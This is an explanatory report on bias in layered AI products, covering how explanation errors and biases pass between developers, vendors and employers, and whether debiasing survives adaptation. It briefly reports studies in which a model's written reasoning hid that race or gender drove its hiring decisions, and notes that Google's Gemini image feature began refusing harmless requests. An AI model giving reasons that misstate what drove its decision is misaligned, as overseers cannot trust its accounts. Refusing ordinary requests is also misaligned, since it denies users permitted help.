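Hopkins, Cen and colleagues prove a general version for a chain of d firms in which each firm has one supplier. Let e₁ be the average squared error of the combined explanation at the end of the chain, and e_d the error of the explanation from the firm furthest upstream. Then, for very small changes to the input,

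e₁ ≤ G^(d−1) × e_d + A × (1 + G + G² + … + G^(d−2))

The full version of *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives formulas for the two constants. The growth factor is G = S + kσ². Here S is an upper limit on the square of how strongly any firm's output responds to its inputs, σ² is the variance of the errors in each firm's explanation, and k is one dimension of the table of numbers that makes up the explanation. The constant A, which represents the new error each firm adds, is kσ² multiplied by an upper limit on the squared size of the true explanations.

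If e_d and A are both 0.01 and G is 1.5, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, from 0.025 for two firms to 0.13 for five. But if G is 0.5, the limit never exceeds 0.02, however long the chain, because each step dampens the errors from earlier ones. Exponential growth is therefore a risk in some chains but not all.

The proof also shows that the error can reach the limit exactly, so no smaller general limit is possible. This happens, for example, if every firm passes its inputs along unchanged. S is then 1, and any error in the explanations makes G greater than 1. If each of five firms in such a chain overstates the effect of experience by 10% and understates the effect of education by 10%, the combined explanation will make experience seem 2.7 times as important as education when the two matter equally.

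The theorem assumes smooth models and errors that average to zero and are independent of anything upstream. To study more complicated chains, the researchers ran a simulation with small neural networks arranged in trees, varying the number of levels and the number of suppliers per model. Each network received the original input and its suppliers' outputs. The researchers made networks further upstream larger and trained them for longer on more data. The input for each case was 12 artificial numbers, and the networks learned to sort the cases into two classes.

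The researchers ran 50 trials and explained 100 cases in each. They compared each case's combined explanation with an "end-to-end" one, made by applying LIME to the whole chain at once. They used 50 or 100 LIME samples per explanation and two sizes of input change.

As the trees became deeper or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The average squared difference between them also rose in the median case and in the cases with the largest differences. It seemed to shrink slightly in the cases with the smallest differences, where it was already tiny.

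The most informative measure for a rejected applicant was how much they would have to change, in the direction an explanation indicated, to reverse the decision. The required change was consistently larger with the combined explanation, and the difference grew with the size of the tree. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would put effort into the wrong things.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues conclude that if a law requires explanations, policymakers must either keep chains short or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as chains grow. There is little evidence for applying this to real products. The researchers acknowledge that their training conditions may not have been realistic, and say that randomly initialised networks would have worked equally well because they were studying explanations rather than predictions. The end-to-end explanations were also estimated from 50 or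 100 samples, so some of the difference comes from noise in the benchmark. The experiments also used 12 numerical inputs that could be adjusted up or down, whereas a CV is text.

The vendor might also avoid the problem by testing the whole chain itself. The researchers assume that firms won't do this, because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries and raise API costs by several orders of magnitude. Explaining all 1,490 rejections with 1,000 queries each would take 1.49 million calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about $1,500, or one dollar per rejected applicant, which is affordable for a decision as important as a job. But the explanation would show only how the whole product treats an applicant, not which component was responsible.

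### Replacing one part at a time

A more direct way to locate a fault is to replace one component, keep everything else the same, and run the same applicants through the product again. Engineers find faults in ordinary machines this way. The method works even when the model is too complex to explain, but secrecy is still an obstacle.

The vendor in the hiring case tests two changes, first separately and then together. It replaces the base language model with another company's, and it removes its own scoring advice from the prompt, leaving only a request for a score. Suppose the product shortlists 300 of the 1,000 men every time.

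| Base model | Vendor's prompt | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | 210 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | Kept | 264 | 0.88 |
| Original | Removed | 234 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | Removed | 270 | 0.90 |

Replacing the model raises the ratio by 0.18, and removing the prompt raises it by 0.08. Making both changes raises it by 0.20, less than the 0.26 it would be if the two causes were independent.

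Separately, the changes help 54 and 24 women, a total of 78, but together they help only 60. If neither change knocks any woman off the list, at least 18 women must get through after either change alone. Suppose one of them would have scored 66 without any deductions, and the cut-off is 60. The original model deducts four points for her career break and the vendor's prompt leads to the loss of another four, so she scores 58. Either using a different model or removing the prompt would raise her score to 62, so the developer and the vendor can each truthfully say that changing the other's part would have been enough for her to pass.

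The test therefore gives no unique way to divide the blame. If the vendor replaces the model first, the model seems to account for 0.18 of the improvement and the prompt for 0.02. If it removes the prompt first, the prompt seems to account for 0.08 and the model for 0.12. Averaging over both orders gives 0.15 for the model and 0.05 for the prompt. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is a reasonable convention for sharing a bill. But it depends on a choice about how to treat the overlap, and no further testing of the product could show that this choice is right.

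The results are more useful for deciding what to fix. Replacing the model achieves most of the possible gain and raises the ratio above four-fifths, while removing the prompt alone does not. Doing both adds only six more women than replacing the model alone. If the model's scores vary slightly from run to run, that difference could be chance, so the vendor should repeat each test several times.

The vendor can remove the prompt, but the product needs a model, so the vendor can only test the model's effect by replacing it with another. The 0.88 figure therefore reflects the difference between two models, and the replacement may also be biased. Another replacement might have given 0.75 or 0.95. Even after both changes, the product shortlists 30 fewer women than men. The remaining gap could come from the new model, the retrieved CVs or the employer's job description. Testing every combination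 of changes to two components takes four runs, but five components would take 32.

### Who can run the test

The vendor is best placed to find out which part caused the harm. It controls the prompt, can usually send the same requests to another company's model, and knows how the software turns outputs into scores. But it needs the employer's permission to reuse the CVs. The vendor can also keep and compare old versions of the model if the weights are open, but if it uses the model through an API, it can't remove any instructions that the host adds.

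The developer can compare versions of its own model, or retrain it without a suspect source of text. But it normally lacks the vendor's full product, the CVs and the cut-off. The employer can rewrite its job description and screen the applicants again. It can also put the same CVs through a rival product, but it learns little about the cause because the whole product changes at once. The applicant can't run any of these tests.

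The vendor also has a stake in the answer. It chooses the replacement model, and one with unusually little bias would make the original look worse and the vendor's prompt look less important. An independent auditor could choose instead if the vendor opened its systems or the rules of evidence allowed a court to order it to. The auditor would first have to reproduce the original 0.70. Nobody outside the host can do that if the host has retired the model that scored the applicants and the vendor kept no copy.

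## Can a bias be removed from the model itself?

When the vendor in the hiring case replaced the language model with another company's, the impact ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.88. The vendor might therefore ask the original model's developer to correct it, which could help everyone else who builds on it. The developer can change the training data, train the model on people's judgements of its answers, make it unlearn particular associations, or alter its internal calculations as it runs. Each of these methods has reduced some measured biases. But developers can only test for a bias, because they can't confirm that it has gone by looking inside the model. A correction that suits one use can also make the model worse for another.

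### Changing the training data

Researchers often measure stereotyping with pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a score of 50 means no overall preference. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two common collections of such pairs.

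*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculated these scores for more than 780 copies of models saved at different stages of training. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the scores rose most sharply during the first 7% of the main training run, while the model was still learning basic language. The model's bias toward a stereotype also tended to be stronger when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the training text. Both findings suggest that efforts to remove bias should start with the training text.

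Deciding which text to remove is harder. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. The effect of mixing sources was no easier to predict. Two models, each trained on a single collection, scored 60.97 and 61.92 on StereoSet, while a model trained on a mixture of the two collections scored 63.49.

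Some of these differences may be due to chance. The same study compared ten copies of another small model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by about four points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A developer who removed Reddit data, retrained once and saw a two-point improvement could not be confident that removing the data was the reason.

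Filtering can also remove text by the people it ought to protect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that data filters disproportionately discard text in African American Language, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

### Training on human preferences

Developers can train a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They often do this by training a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusting the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judges mark down sexist or racist answers, the language model learns to avoid them. The method corrects only the biases that the judges notice and the examples cover.

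Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found this weakness in an earlier generation of models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models texts in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the same texts in standard English. They then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". In a separate test, they used prompts that explicitly mentioned African Americans.

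The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect alone hinted at race, a change small enough to be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for training with human feedback had no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

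Newer models show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, including whether the person was hireable. All 19 answered yes more often when the same text contained a Black name instead of a white one, by three percentage points on average. They all answered yes less often when a text was in African American English instead of standard English, by about 31 points.

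The dialect figure comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions, and few people write a CV in that style. It might also reflect a bias against informal writing of any kind. Hofmann and colleagues tested that explanation on the older models, using Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their results. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. Someone who tested these models only by swapping names would conclude that they favour Black applicants. Dialect bias may be worse in products that rank people, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that it grows when a model compares texts directly.

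Preference training can also introduce differences in hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had gone through the later stages of training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. In ten pairs of models from before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates grew to two and a half times what it had been.

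The researchers looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully open. Safety examples in that data that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

These results seem to contradict Yahia and colleagues, who found that later training barely changes stereotype scores, but those scores measure which sentences a model prefers, which is a different task from choosing a candidate. Part of the increase that Wang and colleagues measured also comes from the models starting to do the task properly. Before the later training, the models hardly responded to qualifications. Afterwards, qualifications counted for 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Compared with the weight on qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly faster and the penalty for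 disability grew more slowly.

The product in the invented hiring case disadvantages women, while this study found the opposite. Real models can be biased in either direction. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models anonymised CVs adapted to Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from languages, hobbies and volunteering, and favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and white men. A developer that trained its model to score women higher everywhere would reduce the gender gap in the Singapore study but widen it in the other.

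### Unlearning

Ordinary training makes the example text more probable. The simplest form of unlearning reverses this procedure, adjusting the weights to make chosen examples less probable. Doing this for too long ruins the model, so researchers combine it with further training that preserves the rest of its behaviour.

A developer can make a model forget someone's phone number by pushing the number's probability towards zero. Removing a gender bias about nurses is more delicate, because the model must still be able to write "nurse" but should be equally likely to do so after "he" and "she".

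Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained models to make stereotyped sentences less probable and their opposites more probable, without changing the probabilities of unrelated sentences. This could easily go too far and reverse the bias, so the researchers swapped the two sets of sentences whenever the score for one kind of bias fell below 50. For Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model, the StereoSet score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, and a measure of general language ability dropped by only 0.4 points. The method also worked on CrowS-Pairs, which the researchers had not used for training, where the score for religion fell from 74.3 to 52.4.

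This is one of the better results for any model-level fix, though it concerns sentences and not decisions about people. A score near 50 also doesn't rule out strong biases, because a model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly prefers the opposite in the other half scores exactly 50. Nor can the score show whether the association is gone or has only stopped affecting the answers. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the research on unlearning overlooks this distinction. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is not enough evidence to establish that removal lasts through later updates.

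Reducing one bias can increase another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods on ten models. One changed the weights, two altered internal calculations and one added an instruction to the prompt. Each method targeted gender, race, religion or profession, which made 160 experiments, and the researchers then measured all four biases. They used a score that combines language ability L with the stereotype score S:

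combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

If L is 90 and S is 60, the combined score is 72. Suppose a correction lowers S to 55 but damages the model's language ability, lowering L to 75. The combined score drops to 67.5, even though the model shows less stereotyping.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the experiments, and it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the checks on other biases. The method that changed the weights was best at lowering the targeted stereotype score, which it did in 72.5% of its runs. The test has only 78 items on religion, so one item changes the religion score by more than a point. The models were also small, with at most about seven billion weights, and the damage to language was generally greatest in the smallest.

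Side effects like these are plausible because a single weight contributes to many associations. *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which tries to trace bias to particular layers of a model, observes that the same weights encode both how a model describes groups and what resources it assigns to them. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites research that found a similar problem in conventional machine learning, where improving fairness for one characteristic worsened it for another in 57.5% of scenarios on average.

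### Editing internal representations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands, called an activation. Developers can change these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. A researcher runs many CVs through the model, and at some layer the average activation is (5, 4) for men's CVs and (1, 1) for women's. Subtracting one from the other gives (4, 3), the direction in which the model's representations of men and women differ. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one:

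u = (0.8, 0.6)

To find how far an activation lies along this direction, the researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The average man is at 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4 and the average woman at 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4. The midpoint, b, is 3.9.

The edit moves every activation v to that midpoint:

new v = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

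One applicant's CV has the activation (0, 4), which is at 2.4 along u. The edit shifts it by 1.5 in that direction, to (1.2, 4.9), which is at 3.9. Every applicant is at 3.9 after the edit, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell men from women. Everything at right angles to u stays the same. Setting b to zero would remove the direction entirely, which is what "projecting it out" usually means, but this can move activations to values that never occur in normal use.

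The edit also removes anything else the model represents along u. If the model represents experience partly along u, the edit will blur differences in experience too. This is a real possibility in hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies an internal direction for expertise and reports that pushing models along it noticeably changed whom they would hire.

### The hiring experiment

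In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared this kind of edit with anti-bias instructions. They took real CVs from people in IT, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

In a bare version of the task, the warnings worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points in all four open-weight models. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from two points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points. Asking those three to reason before answering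 removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, a test that used an older Claude model. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates, and they persisted after the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

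Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open-weight models, shifting their internal activations to the midpoint along the race and gender directions at every layer. They derived these directions from a separate set of artificial examples. The gaps usually fell below one point, and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the CVs signalled race not through names but through membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. On a broad test of knowledge, three of the models lost about one point or less, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

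This is the strongest evidence that, in hiring, a model-level fix can outperform an instruction. But the study covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

### What a clean test can miss

Matching the averages does not remove every trace of a characteristic. Suppose that, on some internal scale, every woman's CV has the value 3, while half of the men's have 1 and half have 5. The averages already match, since both are 3, but a model that checks whether the value is close to 3 can still tell every woman's CV from every man's.

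*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method for removing more complicated patterns like this one. The researchers train a new classifier to test whether the characteristic can still be recovered from the edited activations, and another to check that the activations are still useful for the original task. If the first classifier fails, that doesn't prove the characteristic is gone, because a different classifier might still recover it.

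Equal decisions don't prove that a bias has been removed from the model either. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair matched on income, credit score and everything else relevant, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with white-associated names. However, the average difference in how the model internally represented the two groups grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

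The researchers tested whether that difference could affect a decision by adding a magnified version of it to 32 approved applications with white names. When they added it at some of the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Subtracting it from refused applications with Black names produced hardly any approvals. In a second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, approvals were easier to produce than refusals.

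The magnification was as high as 40 times the average difference, far more than an ordinary application would produce. The experiment therefore shows that the model's decisions can respond to the signal, but the equal approval rates suggest that they normally don't. The signal might still affect decisions in a new setting, just as adding company descriptions to the hiring task revealed gaps that hadn't appeared without them.

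Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to find where the model stored this information. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, some of which people can interpret. None of the features that differed between the groups was recognisably connected with race. The information may be spread across many features, or the tool may have been too coarse. Either way, a developer could not use these results to identify which parts of the model to repair.

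That leaves testing, which can put an upper limit on how common a problem is, but only among cases like those tested. If the developer swaps the applicant's sex in 1,000 CVs and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar CVs would be affected. The developer learns little from this test about CVs from another country, or about what happens when an employer also gives the model a page about its culture.

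### When fairness criteria conflict

Even if a developer could remove any difference, it would still have to decide which ones to remove, and some reasonable goals are incompatible.

Imagine a system that selects people from a group. Four quantities describe how well it does:

- p is the share of the group who are qualified.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the system selects.
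- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people whom it selects.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected people who are qualified.

In a group of N people, p × N are qualified, and the system selects TPR × p × N of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people it selects. Dividing that by the total number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

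FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false selections or finds no qualified people. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV and TPR both at 0.8.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 160 |
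| Unqualified people selected | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The system selects the same share of qualified people in both groups, and the same share of those it selects are qualified. Yet an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B, and the impact ratio is 0.40. Selecting 500 people from group B would raise the ratio to 1.00, but at least 300 would be unqualified.

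Which difference matters depends on how being selected affects the person. If a bank uses the system to choose customers for a fraud investigation, "qualified" means guilty, and a false positive is an innocent customer under suspicion. Innocent people in group A would have good reason to object. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified applicant who gets an interview, and rejecting a qualified applicant is the more serious error for applicants. An employer might therefore care more about equal true positive rates.

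The conflict does not arise in the invented hiring case, because the men and women are equally qualified. But the employer and the bank may use the same model from the developer, and no single adjustment to its weights could settle the choice for both.

### Corrections that spoil another use

Raman and colleagues argue against general debiasing using the example of racial covenants in property deeds, which comes from a real project. California law requires Santa Clara County to find and redact these clauses in its more than 24 million property records. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model from Mistral to find the covenants. On a test set, everything the model flagged was a racial covenant, and it found 99% of those present. It processed 5.2 million pages in six days for $258, and the researchers estimate that one person would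 need almost ten years. Keyword searches do badly at this task because "white" may also be a surname or part of a street name.

Nobody in that project tried a debiased model, so the claim that one would fail is a prediction. The likelihood of failure depends on how the model is debiased. A model trained not to write racist sentences may still recognise them in a deed, and fine-tuning might restore any ability it had lost. Failure seems much more likely if an edit removes information about race from every layer of the model.

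Google's image generator showed how a correction can be applied too widely. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that created pictures of people. It produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and Google paused it within weeks, according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players would not see only one ethnicity. Variety was a sensible default for a picture of somebody walking a dog, but the tuning did not allow for requests where it was plainly wrong, such as a picture of German soldiers in 1943. Over time, the model also began to refuse harmless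 requests. Raghavan does not specify how much of the tuning changed the underlying image model, Imagen 2, and how much changed the software around it, but the mistake would have been the same in either place.

### Is fairness a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about safety in general. Their main concern was deliberate misuse. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one, because the harm lies in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. To stop a model writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it writing any emails. They concluded that most defences belong outside the model. They thought the argument also applied to many cases of bias, "though less strongly", but did not work this out in detail. Raman and colleagues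 extend the argument to fairness, which they say emerges through a model's deployment and use.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some corrections should be made in the model and others in the system around it. The evidence on bias favours this view.

Some failures are faults in nearly every use. Raman and colleagues themselves mention speech recognition that makes more errors for speakers of African American English, and skin-cancer detection that is less accurate on darker skin. A developer who trains a speech model on more recordings of those speakers will improve it for courts, hospitals and call centres without knowing which will use it. The same goes for a model that invents reasons to prefer one sex. In an example from *Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias, a prompt described two job candidates as tied. The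 original model broke the tie by making up gendered differences in creativity and analytical ability. The corrected model, which needed no information about the employer, introduced further criteria relevant to the job and did not link them to gender.

The edit that Karvonen and Marks tested is different because it works only if whoever applies it knows what the model will be used for. Hiding an applicant's race and sex makes sense when a model is screening CVs. It would be a poor choice for a model that searches old deeds or answers medical questions where sex affects the diagnosis. Because the edit operates while the model runs, a company could switch it on for one product and leave it off for another.

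A screening vendor that uses an open-weight model could make this edit itself. For vendors that use an API, the developer could offer the edit as a setting, and each vendor could turn it on and test it with real job descriptions.

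## Does a correction last once others adapt or update the model?

Suppose the developer in the hiring case corrects its model, and tests show that the model now treats men's and women's CVs alike. The correction helps applicants only if it still works after the vendor adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it on CVs or writing a new prompt. The vendor's own corrections may also stop working if the developer replaces the model on which the vendor tested them.

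### Bias transfer after fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named and tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the theory that social biases a language model learns in its original training carry over into the systems people build by fine-tuning it. If the hypothesis holds, a developer can protect many products by correcting one model; otherwise, vendors would do better to examine their own data.

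The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, for two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations, added random noise to some of its weights, or replaced all the weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned.

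The fine-tuned models had much the same biases whether or not the researchers had corrected the original model. Even after the strongest correction, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In the toxicity task, erasing the original training or adding noise reduced the typical bias a little, but the largest biases remained.

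Most of the bias seemed to come from the fine-tuning data. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% improvement in how well the model recognised women in that occupation relative to men. Reducing the original model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% improvement.

Vendors control their own fine-tuning data, but two simple changes to such data did not remove bias in experiments by Steed and colleagues. When they balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the biases hardly changed. When they removed every mention of identity terms such as "gay" from the Wikipedia comments, the fine-tuned model still treated the word as toxic. The same removal worked on a model that started from random weights, so the remaining bias evidently came from the original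 training.

Other early studies found more transfer from the original model to its adapted versions. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin and Barbieri, 2021) reported that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning could make the fine-tuned versions less biased. Salman, Jain and colleagues found that a model's biases could persist after adaptation even when the new training data had been explicitly cleaned of them.

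Fine-tuning can also worsen a model's flaws. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines errors of reasoning, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Training to follow instructions increased these errors in T5 models, but increased some and reduced others in OLMo. More generally, fine-tuning can weaken a developer's safeguards.

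### Bias transfer after prompting

Many vendors adapt a model only through prompts and never fine-tune it. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) tested whether bias transfers in that case, using four models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

Their main test had 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to decide which worker the pronoun referred to. Only one answer made sense in half of the sentences, and either was possible in the rest. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose it for "he" than for "she", first using the model's raw next-word probabilities and then using an ordinary multiple-choice prompt.

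They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of results, which is 1 if the two sets follow exactly the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. In a separate question-answering test, it was at least 0.98 for biases about age, but as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

Prompting can reduce the size of the bias even when the correlation is high. If a prompt halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 10 with a simple prompt, though occupations still leaned the same way.

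Prompts designed to reduce bias had uneven effects. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid bias lowered its average gap only from 27.8 points to 25.8, and asking it to reconsider its answers raised the gap slightly. A method that first put neutral placeholders in the question and then restored the original words cut the gap to 5.7 points and the correlation to 0.69. But with the same method, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. A vendor therefore can't assume that a corrective prompt that works on one model will work on another.

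### Does changing the weights make the difference?

The results may conflict because fine-tuning overwrites the weights that store a bias, while prompting leaves them unchanged. But the two main studies also differ in other ways. RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words and is far smaller than the newer models, which were trained to continue text. Steed and colleagues used different measures of bias before and after fine-tuning, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure throughout, which makes a high correlation more likely.

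The studies also had different aims. Sivakumar and colleagues compared biases before and after prompting, and say they make no claim about causes. Steed and colleagues changed the original model to test the effect. They too found a correlation in the unaltered model (0.43 in one task and 0.59 in the other), yet correcting the original model barely helped. Similar stereotypes in the original training text and the fine-tuning data could produce such a correlation.

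A more recent experiment used newer models and included both a deliberate correction and fine-tuning. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, trained three models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1 8B, this correction reduced the stereotyped answers' share of the probability from 78% to 53%.

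The researchers then fine-tuned the corrected and uncorrected models to predict people's employment, income or credit risk. They used three measures of fairness between men and women to compare the corrected and uncorrected versions of the three models on three datasets. The corrected version did better in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the three measures.

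The correction survived fine-tuning but lost most of its effect. In the employment and income tasks, the models gave men and women positive predictions at different rates, and that gap shrank by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Llama's income gap, for example, went from 30.8 points to 30.3. Some of that gap reflects differences in the income data, which correcting a model's associations would not remove. On the much smaller credit dataset, the gap between men and women halved for one model and more than doubled for another.

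The fine-tuning method may have helped the correction last. Arzaghi and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning that changes every weight might preserve less of the correction.

Even so, changing the weights does not necessarily erase a bias. Yahia and colleagues compared three small models before and after the later stages of training, which change the weights. They scrambled the word that named a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then copied in activations from an unscrambled run. Activations from the earlier version restored the preference in the later version about as well as the later version's own activations did. Activations from the later version also restored it in the earlier one. The later training had left the internal representation of the stereotype largely intact.

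### When a vendor undoes the developer's correction

A company that fine-tunes a model may have good reason to reverse the developer's correction. For example, a developer might train a model to ignore sex, and a health company might then fine-tune it to estimate the risk of heart disease. The company would need the estimates to depend on a patient's sex, but it wouldn't want them to depend on race. The second case study in *AI Supply Chains* examines what happens when upstream and downstream aims differ like this.

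Hopkins, Cen and colleagues write the developer's fairness constraint as

f_p(X) ⊥ X₁ | Z

Here f_p is the developer's model, X is the information about a person, and X₁ is the protected characteristic, in this case sex. The formula means that, among people with the same Z, knowing a person's sex doesn't help predict the model's output. If Z is empty, the model must select men and women at the same rate. If Z is the true outcome, the model must have the same true and false positive rates for both.

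The theorem treats a model as a weighted sum of features, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are the patterns it has learned to detect. Fine-tuning keeps the features and replaces the developer's weights w with new weights r:

f_p(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

f_v(x) = r₁φ₁(x) + r₂φ₂(x) + …

Three numbers describe how far each model falls short of perfect independence:

- ε_p is the fastest rate at which the average output of the developer's model changes with sex, for people with the same Z.
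- ε_v is the same quantity for the health company's model.
- η_v is the corresponding rate for race in the health company's model.

The health company wants ε_v to be large enough to be medically useful and η_v to be as small as possible. The theorem states that

(ε_v ÷ ε_p) × A ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × B

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and A and B are constants for a given pair of models. The left side shows that the health company can undo the constraint, but the more it does so, the larger its weights must be. The right side shows that larger weights require a larger η_v, unless B changes. Combining the two gives

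η_v ≥ (A ÷ B) × (ε_v ÷ ε_p)

Suppose A ÷ B is 0.002 and the health company needs ε_v to be 0.1. If the developer's constraint leaves ε_p at 0.01, η_v must be at least 0.02. If the developer is ten times as strict, with ε_p at 0.001, η_v must be at least 0.2, so making the model ignore sex more completely makes it harder for the health company to get the model to ignore race.

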